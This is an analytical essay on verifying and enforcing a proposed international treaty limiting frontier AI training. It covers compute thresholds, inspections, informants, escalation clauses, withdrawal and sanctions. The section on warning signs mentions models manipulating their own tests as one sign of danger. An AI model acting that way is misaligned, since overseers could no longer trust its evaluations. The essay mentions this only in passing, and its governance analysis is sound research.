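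The draft would also require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored site. The H100 is the predecessor of Nvidia's H200 and about as fast at arithmetic. The draft converts other chips into "H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. The table gives the authors' estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two thresholds, and how hard the clusters would be to find. They assume that the chips use a fast number format and run at half their top speed.

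| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Very difficult |

Other governments would need to know where a country's chips are and what they are being used to compute. Inspectors can estimate a training run's total FLOP from the number of chips and the hours they spend on it. A government that wanted to cheat would presumably try to evade whichever check is weakest, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Verification would therefore be little use unless it could establish both what the registered chips are doing and whether there are large undeclared sites.

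The thresholds would also need regular revision, because training keeps getting more efficient and the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink every year. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods too. Such research would be much harder to check than hardware, because some of it takes only a few people and ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to check it, and acknowledges that work on verification could also serve as a guide for evaders.

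### Checks that need the government's consent

Under the draft, each government has 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register of them, listing the location, type and number of chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. It must also show the treaty's technical staff the code and data before a training run that needs approval.

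A declaration shows only what a government claims, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. But inspectors can test the claim, as they did with North Korea's false statement about its plutonium in 1992. Declarations need no new technology, but they do need an institution with the authority to demand them, which is why Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) rates hardware inventories as hard to introduce soon. If a government later expels the inspectors, other governments still have its last inventory, which remains a useful count of the chips but may soon be wrong about where they are.

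Inspectors could start work almost at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave (Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Watching the gate worked because a missile is too big to leave any other way, but an AI model can be sent out through a cable, and a room full of chips looks the same whatever it is calculating. AI inspectors would therefore need to see the code as well, and few people are qualified to read it. Andersson Sundén and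 colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Inspectors' knowledge also goes out of date quickly once they leave. North Korea held its first nuclear test nearly four years after it expelled inspectors in December 2002. By contrast, a site with 10,000 H100s could break the draft treaty's ban little more than a day after its inspectors left, giving other governments almost no time to respond first. The breach would not necessarily produce anything dangerous, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect danger.

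Devices could do some of the inspectors' work, so fewer foreigners would need to enter the site. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that would allow only approved software to run and would record what it did. Separate equipment could copy the data passing between chips or measure their power use. Inspectors could test a government's account of a training run by repeating part of the run on computers that both sides trusted and comparing the results. A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so slow connections would make large-scale training impractical but still allow the permitted use of finished models.

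Most of this technology is not ready to withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round both the chip features and the separate devices until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but that the vast majority of methods needed years of work. Scher and colleagues expect robust features inside chips to take two to five years.

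In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that could be in place in about a year for confirming where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed these methods for American export controls, under which the United States can refuse to sell more chips to a buyer that doesn't cooperate. A treaty body would have no such power over a country that makes its own chips. It would also need equipment that neither side suspected the other of rigging. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to solve this problem by recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

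A defiant government could disconnect a device that only reports, although the other governments would notice that the reports had stopped. The draft also allows for features that would let the treaty's governing council switch chips off remotely when it cannot verify compliance. Of these methods, only remote shutdown could still restrain a government after it had expelled the inspectors, but it is also the one governments are least likely to accept, because a rival or a hacker might find a way to use the switch. The council also acts by consensus and at first consists only of the United States and China, so it could not switch off either country's chips without that country's agreement.

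### Checks that work from outside

Companies' sales records are probably the best place to start. Nvidia designs most AI chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Their records, and those of the firms that assemble servers, already exist and would show roughly how many chips had reached a country, even if it had expelled inspectors.

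Foreign sales records are far from complete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even at the low end of that range, 10,000 of the chips in one place could reach the proposed ban's threshold in little more than a day. The records also omit chips made in China, so they will cover less of the country's total stock as its chip industry grows.

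Governments can already look for large data centres in satellite images without anyone's permission. A site with more than 10,000 H100s usually covers a lot of ground, has its own electrical substation and gives off a lot of heat. The chips alone use about seven megawatts. This method works much less well for sites with around 1,000 chips and hardly at all for smaller ones. A state could also spread its training over several smaller sites, which is why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than search for buildings.

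Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control agreements and found ten clauses against interfering with this kind of surveillance and seven against hiding things from it. All 17 come from treaties between two states. The draft would extend both rules to a treaty open to every country. Most countries have no spy satellites and would have to rely on what the United States or China chose to share. A public database could help them a little. The IAEA already runs a system that collects news, scientific papers and trade information twice a day, and Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar one for AI without any government's consent.

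Intelligence agencies can go further by intercepting messages, breaking into computers and recruiting agents. Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the treaty's staff collected. Outsiders can't judge how well this would work, and other countries may not believe the results. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and it was wrong. Other countries would have the same doubts about an American accusation against China, or a Chinese one against the United States, unless somebody more neutral could confirm part of it. The IAEA deals with this by comparing a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and information from other sources. A state that expels inspectors makes its declarations much harder to test.

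Using all these sources, other governments could probably estimate how many chips a defiant state had and locate its largest data centres. Unless a spy or an informant told them, they could not tell whether a training run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. They could more easily check that a site was not running at all, since an idle data centre uses little power and gives off little heat. The draft makes some use of this difference by requiring a government to power off any AI hardware whose use the treaty's staff can't verify. Analysts could monitor a large site from outside to see whether the government had done so.

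### Refusal as a breach

If outsiders cannot prove what is happening inside a closed site, they need a rule about the refusal itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty could make non-cooperation a procedural breach, regardless of what is inside the site, and that the other parties could also presume the state is hiding a violation. The procedural rule is easier to defend because it doesn't require guessing what is inside. It also has a nuclear precedent in the IAEA's 1993 finding against North Korea, which had refused to open two sites.

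The draft treaty only partly addresses refusals of access. Once the council has approved a challenge inspection, the government concerned must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. A refusal would clearly break this rule, but the draft does not specify what the other parties may conclude from it. The draft also does not address the most likely kind of refusal, which is a veto in the council. The council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites before the duty to grant access applied.

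The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia have a similar weakness. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) explains that a joint commission of the two countries oversees the treaties and decides by consensus. When Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023, the United States could accuse it of a breach, but the commission could not rule on the accusation without Russia's agreement.

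Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings, for example in data on electricity use or chip exports, should trigger an inspection automatically, so that governments don't have to request one. They note that states have historically not asked for challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspect. Automatic inspections seem a clear improvement on the draft, although somebody would have to decide what counts as unusual, and the United States and China would fight hard over the definition.

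States also have honest reasons for keeping inspectors out. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness needed to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. A military data centre may contain battle plans unrelated to AI training, and a company's model may be worth billions to a thief. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspectorate, partly because of a similar dispute between governments over commercial confidentiality, according to War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website.

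The draft treaty permits parties, as a last resort, to use force against AI hardware in another country, so its register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Iran's fears about telling inspectors where its uranium is show how seriously a government may take this risk. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both of them could retaliate if attacked, and most countries could not.

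It would help to separate what inspectors need to find out from how they find it out. The draft already allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Baker and colleagues describe secure computers that could examine a model and release only a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried out an early version with Anthropic, although current chips are probably not secure enough for use between rival states. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for challenge inspections. A state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but if it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way.

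An AI agreement could adopt the same rule. A government could refuse one form of access without penalty if it offered another that resolved the same question, but refusing every form would be a breach. The other parties should be slower to presume that a government is hiding a training run. That presumption would be reasonable if a site closed to inspectors was using far more electricity than its declared work required, but weak if the only evidence was a rival's accusation.

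### Informants

An insider could explain what the chips are for, which satellite images can't show. But an engineer on a secret training run is a participant who suffers no obvious harm from it and has no union to pass on a complaint. Most of the ILO's witnesses from Myanmar, by contrast, were victims, and many had already fled.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models, so there would be few potential informants. If each person on a project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 people would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. The real chances may well be lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and have them watch one another. Baker and colleagues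 call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but for this reason consider their effectiveness uncertain.

Some AI engineers are worried about their work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Signing a letter to one's own government is much safer than reporting a state secret to a foreign one. But unlike the villagers of Myanmar, engineers could easily find well-paid work abroad if they managed to leave.

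The draft treaty's protections for informants cover employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who are at risk. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or threaten them, and confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting a violation are void. Informants can report anonymously, and other parties must offer them and their families asylum and travel documents. The asylum provision has precedents in American law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

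A government that has already expelled inspectors is unlikely to respect a ban on punishing informants. Protections that other countries can provide on their own, such as asylum and a secure way to make contact, would matter much more. These need to be in place before a crisis, because telling engineers about a reporting channel would be very difficult once their government had become hostile. The ILO's protection for complainants in Myanmar came too late for the people convicted in 2003.

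Asylum also helps only those who can leave. Some will have parents or children whom the government can punish in their place. Payment might persuade more informants to come forward, but Scher and colleagues note that other states could see this as paying people to defect.

The treaty's staff would have to handle each tip carefully, because publishing a fact that only six people knew could identify the source. It would usually be safer to use the tip to decide where to point a satellite or request an inspection, and then publish only what that revealed. This would also protect states from false reports. The commissioners on Myanmar could compare accounts from many villages, but a claim about a secret training run might come from one person with a grudge. Investigators would need to check it against chip sales or electricity use.

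### How close verification is

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these problems together. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve of them (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the two governments should turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification) and say the methods vary in maturity. They want research on verification that both countries can trust, but they do not present a finished system and say practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

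Other experts are more confident. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers) argues that if inspectors could question staff and examine equipment, it would already be extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more cautious, finding that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements but that others would need major investment. The Initiative thinks that with serious effort, governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years.

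These estimates conflict less than they appear to. The optimistic ones are mostly about governments that have let inspectors or equipment into their data centres, and the article in AI Frontiers may well be right about that case. Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic because they ask whether the technology could withstand deception by a well-resourced state. None of these sources offers a reliable way to measure a training run inside a site that inspectors may not enter.

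Analysts disagree more deeply about whether China and the United States would accept any of this. Before the leaders' summit, McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended strict export controls to change its mind. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the new dialogue should be a modest exchange of technical practices and should not aim for an arms-control deal. The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

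*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes an interview in which the US vice president, JD Vance, was asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said that he did not know, because China might carry on. Better verification could show a government willing to pause whether its rival had stopped too, though it would not make a defiant government stop. The two countries could test the verification equipment together before agreeing to any limits. This would be much easier while they are still talking than after one has accused the other of cheating.

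## Escalation clauses and withdrawal from an AI agreement

Once a government has shut inspectors out, the other members have to decide how to respond. Much research on AI agreements doesn't cover that decision. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, ends its analysis at the detection of a violation. An escalation clause specifies what happens next if a breach continues.

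### The choices in an escalation clause

Drafters have to settle who may complain, who finds the facts, who decides and by what majority, and how long each step may take. They also have to choose what happens if nobody acts, which may be the most important choice because international bodies often fail to act. The table compares the ILO's rules with those of the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence and the snapback rule in the 2015 Iran deal.

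| | ILO | Draft AI treaty | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Members that have ratified the convention, any Conference delegate, the Governing Body | Any party | Any government in the deal |
| Who finds the facts | Three independent commissioners | Treaty staff, American and Chinese agencies, agreed inspectors | No independent finding needed |
| Who decides | Governing Body, then Conference, by majority | Executive Council, by consensus | The complaining government, unless the Security Council votes to keep sanctions lifted |
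| Deadline for a penalty | None | None | About 65 days |
| If nobody acts | No penalty | No penalty, unless a party takes protective action | Sanctions return |

The draft handles fact-finding the way treaties between two states usually do. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-state treaties, the parties inspect each other. In treaties with more members, an international organisation carries out the verification in almost half of the mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from neutral staff are harder to dismiss as political, which matters a lot if the finding will trigger a penalty. The draft gives its own staff a part in inspections, but both the accused state and the state that requested a challenge inspection must approve the inspectors. Without a list agreed in advance,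 the accused state could spend weeks objecting to names.

The decision rule is a bigger problem because each of the Executive Council's first two members, the United States and China, can block any ruling against itself. Taking away the accused state's vote would not be enough, because its rival would then decide alone. The council would need more members, or an independent panel would have to make the ruling.

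### Articles XI and XII of the draft treaty

Under Article XI, a party that suspects a breach first asks the government concerned for an explanation and notifies the treaty's Director-General and Executive Council. The government must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. The closest existing equivalent for AI is the incident channel between the United States and China, which has no known deadline for answering.

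If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complainant can take the matter to the Executive Council and ask for a challenge inspection. The council may have the technical staff collect documents and hold closed sessions. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. Scher and colleagues hoped the process would be fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before resorting to force, but the time limits apply only to the accused state, and the council has no deadline. Most of the ILO's delays also came while its members were deciding.

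The draft does contain some faster powers. A government that discovers an illegal training run must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical staff's approval. The staff can also pause an approved run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. In urgent cases the Director-General can change a compute threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. These powers resemble the interim measures that Romano recommended for environmental treaties.

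The thirty-day rule would be worth extending to disputes. The Director-General could then order a suspect site to shut down on the day it refused entry to inspectors, and the council would have a month to confirm or cancel the order. The draft lets either the United States or China veto any decision by the technical staff, so both would have to give up that right for these orders until the council decided.

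Article XII covers protective actions, which parties may take themselves to stop dangerous AI development elsewhere. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Parties should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But they may skip these in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", and almost any large training run would count as time-sensitive.

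A party needs "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. It does not have to prove intention, because the draft's definitions assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, although the limits are deliberately cautious. No council, court or inspector has to confirm the evidence first.

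Under the draft, a party that takes action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not seize territory or try to overthrow a government. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise the party if the action was unnecessary or disproportionate, although the United States or China could again veto a finding against itself.

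Other parties promise not to retaliate against a protective action that follows these rules. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep this promise after an attack on its own territory. The legal basis for such an action is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers reject force against a threat that is not yet imminent.

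Scher and colleagues argue that governments that understood the danger would act anyway, and that clear rules would deter violators and help prevent abuse. This argument is a good reason to write down the limits, but a weaker reason to let each state judge the evidence alone. The draft needs an option between its council, which may never decide, and its right to use force, which a single government can invoke in a day.

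### A data centre closes its doors

Suppose a state turns inspectors away from a site with 10,000 H100s and starts an illegal training run. On Scher and colleagues' estimates, the run would pass the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP about 28 hours later.

An ILO-type procedure would be far too slow, even at the pace of the quickest Article 33 case. If the members ordered an inquiry on the first day, the commissioners would report in the summer of 2028 and the state would have three months to reply. The annual assembly would adopt measures in about June 2030, but it would only ask members to review their relations with the state. Still, no single country could veto the process, and the inquiry could go ahead without access to the site.

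Under the draft treaty, another party could complain at once. The state would have until midnight on 2 March, eight hours after its run passed the limit, to acknowledge the complaint, and until noon on 6 March to explain itself. If the council immediately approved a challenge inspection, the state would have to open the site by noon on 7 March. Within a week, the other parties would have either access to the site or a second, unmistakable refusal.

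The steps after that have no set dates. If the state was small and the United States and China agreed, the council might call for sanctions by mid-March. If the site was in China or the United States, the process could end with a veto on 6 March. Other governments would then have to choose between acting on their own and doing nothing.

The Iran deal's timetable would allow about 35 days for talks, until 5 April, and another 30 for a vote to keep the sanctions lifted. Without that vote, the sanctions would return on 5 May. An AI treaty could shorten these periods. For example, it could keep the draft's first week, give the technical staff until 14 March to certify that the state had still not let inspectors into the site, and bring agreed penalties into force on 28 March unless the members voted to stop them. The staff would not have to establish what was running inside.

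An automatic rule prevents a veto from blocking penalties, but other governments still have to apply them, which Russia and China refused to do when the sanctions on Iran returned in 2025. These timetables would affect how long the state could exceed the limit without penalty, but they would not stop it from exceeding the limit in the first place.

### Why delay matters

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how delay weakens a penalty. Suppose that a breach gains a state g a month for L months. Other governments detect it with probability p and impose sanctions that cost the state s a month. The sanctions start after a delay of d months and end when the breach does, so they last L − d months. They deter the breach only if their expected cost is greater than the total gain:

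p × s × (L − d) > g × L

The table shows how heavy the sanctions would have to be if the breach gained the state 1 unit a month for 24 months and the chance of detection was 80 per cent.

| Delay in months (d) | Monthly cost of sanctions must exceed (s) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.36 |
| 6 | 1.67 |
| 12 | 2.50 |
| 18 | 5.00 |
| 22 | 15.00 |
| 24 or more | No amount is enough |

In the data-centre example, sanctions would begin after about one month under the shortened timetable and about two months under the Iran timetable. The difference is small enough that negotiators need not argue over every day. The ILO-type procedure would take 39 months. The breach would be over by then, so sanctions would come too late to deter it.

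The model also gives governments a reason not to wait too long for better proof. With an 18-month delay, raising the chance of detection from 80 to 100 per cent would cut the necessary sanctions from 5 to 4. Shortening the delay to 12 months would cut them to 2.5.

In a real breach, a half-trained model may be worth very little, in which case most of the gain would come at the end and early sanctions might persuade the state to give up before it had gained anything. If sanctions continued for two years after the breach, a delay of 18 months would require a monthly cost of just over 1 instead of 5. But a state that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has no reason to stop, and governments often tire of sanctions that hurt their own trade.

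Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a fuller model, in which a leading country and a rival six months behind agree to pause AI development. If the rival cheats, the leader restarts its own programme. This works only if the leader detects the cheating and restarts before the rival catches up. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the time a cheating rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A response that takes ten months would therefore be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. The deadlines in a long agreement should get shorter as it ages, unless the members also limit the growth in computing power.

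In Gan's main example, a 32 per cent chance of catching the rival in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, because both countries value the pause highly. A rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, which may be more than a government worried about extinction can accept. The countries need more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months.

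These figures depend on values Gan chose as illustrations, so the precise dates mean little. The penalty in the model is also dangerous. Gan assumes a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if one country races ahead and 40 per cent if both do, so the leader doubles the risk to everyone when it punishes the cheat by racing too.

### The risk of a false alarm

Faster penalties make governments more likely to punish a state that has done nothing wrong. American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem in 1963 while discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept,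 and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Monitoring under an AI treaty would also raise false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 500 monitored sites and one of them is cheating. Each month the monitoring system has an 80 per cent chance of flagging the cheating site, but it also flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. That would produce about five false alarms a month, and only about one alarm in seven would be genuine. Those odds justify inspecting a site but not imposing sanctions. However, the draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the system would produce about 60 false alarms a year, so the inspections would soon run out.

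Automatic steps work best when the trigger is easy to establish and the measure is easy to reverse. A refusal to admit inspectors is a good trigger. It may have an innocent cause, such as a fire, but a week should be long enough to resolve that. An odd reading in electricity data should lead to an inspection, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, and not directly to a penalty.

A temporary shutdown is also fairly easy to reverse. If an hour on one chip costs $2, keeping 10,000 chips idle for a week costs about $3.4 million, and the other members could repay this if the state turned out to be innocent. They could not undo an air strike that killed workers on the night shift, yet the draft lets a single government launch one on its own judgement. It would be safer to require a finding by the technical staff before anyone used force, although a government that believed it faced extinction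 might well ignore the requirement.

### Warning signs and agreed brakes

Another approach is to act before anyone has broken a rule. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree on early signs that a dangerous ability is approaching, and on which kinds of development they will slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs might include a rapid increase in the research AI does without human help, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. Wagman, who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks this is more realistic than a permanent speed limit because neither government would benefit from losing control of systems with such abilities.

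If the agreement specified which warning signs require a slowdown, a government could slow down without admitting wrongdoing or accusing its rival of cheating. Most of these signs would appear first inside AI companies, though, so the government that had to slow down would often be the first to know about them and could hide them. Chip use is easier to observe from outside. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that compliance is the rational choice. A government could still refuse to slow down, so the agreement would also need an escalation clause.

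Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an added processor that could, in principle, enforce agreed rules. They discuss an arrangement in which a set of rules would expire if the approving countries did not renew it, and the chips would then return to a basic set. This kind of snapback would not depend on other governments to carry it out, but rival states would first have to develop a device that they all trusted.

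### Leaving the agreement

A state that expects to lose a dispute may prefer to leave the treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention, which codifies the general law of treaties, a state normally needs the consent of all the other parties to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Many arms control treaties have an exit clause, which usually lets a state withdraw if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

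Treaties differ in how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons require about three months, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six, and the Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year. For AI, Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, while Finke (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026) recommends four.

Finke and Scher et al. chose different periods because they worry about different states. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit. Members would want to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead, and the fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the exit clause. Scher et al. worry more about the state that is leaving, and want time to ensure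 it cannot build anything dangerous afterwards.

During the 12 months, the departing state would have to hand over or disable all its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the precedents they could readily find. Notice alone would achieve little, because a state leaving an AI treaty would already have the chips. When Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, it was free of the treaty's limits two years later but still had to build the battleships.

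The weakness of requiring a state to destroy its chips before it withdraws is that a government leaving to train more powerful AI is very unlikely to comply. If it kept the chips, it would breach the treaty again, and the other members would have to return to the escalation clause with less time to use it.

A state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing from a treaty. The UN Security Council affirmed this for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in Resolution 1887 in 2009, six years after North Korea announced its exit. The resolution also encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand its return from a state that leaves its safeguards agreement. Chip exporters could put the same condition in their contracts. A defiant state would probably keep the chips, but it would then have trouble buying more.

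A government might instead claim that circumstances have changed so fundamentally that the treaty no longer binds it. Finke gives one likely scenario, in which a non-member gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. The Vienna Convention allows this argument only under narrow conditions, and not at all if the change results from the government's own breach.

Scher and colleagues suggest stronger safeguards that negotiators could add. New chips could require licences that several countries must keep renewing, so the others could let a departing state's licences lapse. Members could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. Smaller states that already rent computing power abroad might accept this, but the United States and China almost certainly would not. Under the draft itself, a former member remains exposed to protective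 actions, but its consent to them would have ended with its membership, so an attack would need another legal basis.

The members could also stop a state from leaving during a dispute. Finke notes that under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a state involved in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI treaty could likewise suspend a withdrawal while a complaint is open. But if complaints had no time limit, a rival could trap a member by filing one after another. The rule would work only if the council had a deadline for its ruling, and the draft doesn't set one.

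Some governments stay in a treaty or organization without complying with its rules. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 without withdrawing from it, and Nicaragua has ignored the ILO throughout its notice period. An AI treaty should therefore specify that a state which suspends its own duties is in breach, however it describes the decision.

A fixed term might avoid some of these confrontations, because a dissatisfied government could wait for the agreement to expire. Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. But companies and governments that expected no extension could spend the last year preparing the largest training run they could afford and start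 it on the day the limits lapsed.

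## Sanctions against a state that breaks an AI agreement

Deadlines help only if the members can penalize a state that misses one. Penalties could range from loss of voting rights to an air strike. The table compares them by who would have to act, how soon the state would feel the effect, and who else would be harmed.

| Penalty | Who must act | Time to take effect | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
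| Loss of votes or benefits | The treaty's members | Days | People who relied on the benefits |
| Public listing | An expert body, then banks and investors | Months | Ordinary importers and borrowers |
| Limits on chips and chip-making tools | A few supplier countries | Months to years | Chip companies |
| Limits on cloud access | Countries that host data centres | Minutes to months | Cloud companies |
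| Trade and financial sanctions | Most major trading partners | Days for frozen assets, months for trade | Exporters, consumers, the state's population |
| Remote shutdown of chips | Whoever holds the keys | Minutes to weeks | Every business and hospital using the chips |
| Force | Any state with the means | Hours | Civilians, and everyone if war spreads |

### Votes, benefits and public lists

Losing its vote in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had little effect on Syria. Under the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, only the United States and China would have council votes at first, so no other state could be punished by losing one.

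Losing benefits could hurt a state more. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop outsiders from renting AI chips in their countries or using their AI models online, and a treaty could treat a member in breach the same way. A country whose banks and hospitals ran on foreign models would feel the loss within hours, but a country with good models of its own would not. Such a measure can also harm people it isn't meant to punish. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a licence to supply Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including allies. Allies who fear another such letter have a reason to build their own models, which would make cutting off access a weaker penalty in future.

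Public listing has a better record. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international rules against money laundering. It puts countries with serious gaps on a "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". Its rules are not a treaty, and grey-listing doesn't oblige anyone to stop trading. But banks fear fines from their own regulators, so they check payments to listed countries more closely, charge more or stop dealing with them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut the capital flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. The FATF gives each grey-listed country an action plan, and removes the country from the list after a visit confirms that it has carried out the plan.

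An AI body could publish a similar list of countries that refuse inspections. At first the list would do little more than embarrass them, because banks would face no penalty for lending to data centres there unless their own governments passed a law. Listing also works mainly on governments that want foreign capital. The FATF blacklisted Myanmar in October 2022, and the junta did not change course. In 2023 the FATF suspended Russia's membership but did not add the country to either list, although Ukraine had asked it to.

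### What chip controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on this kind of penalty.

The effect on China's computing power is large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, and its best has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's estimated output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's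 through 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030.

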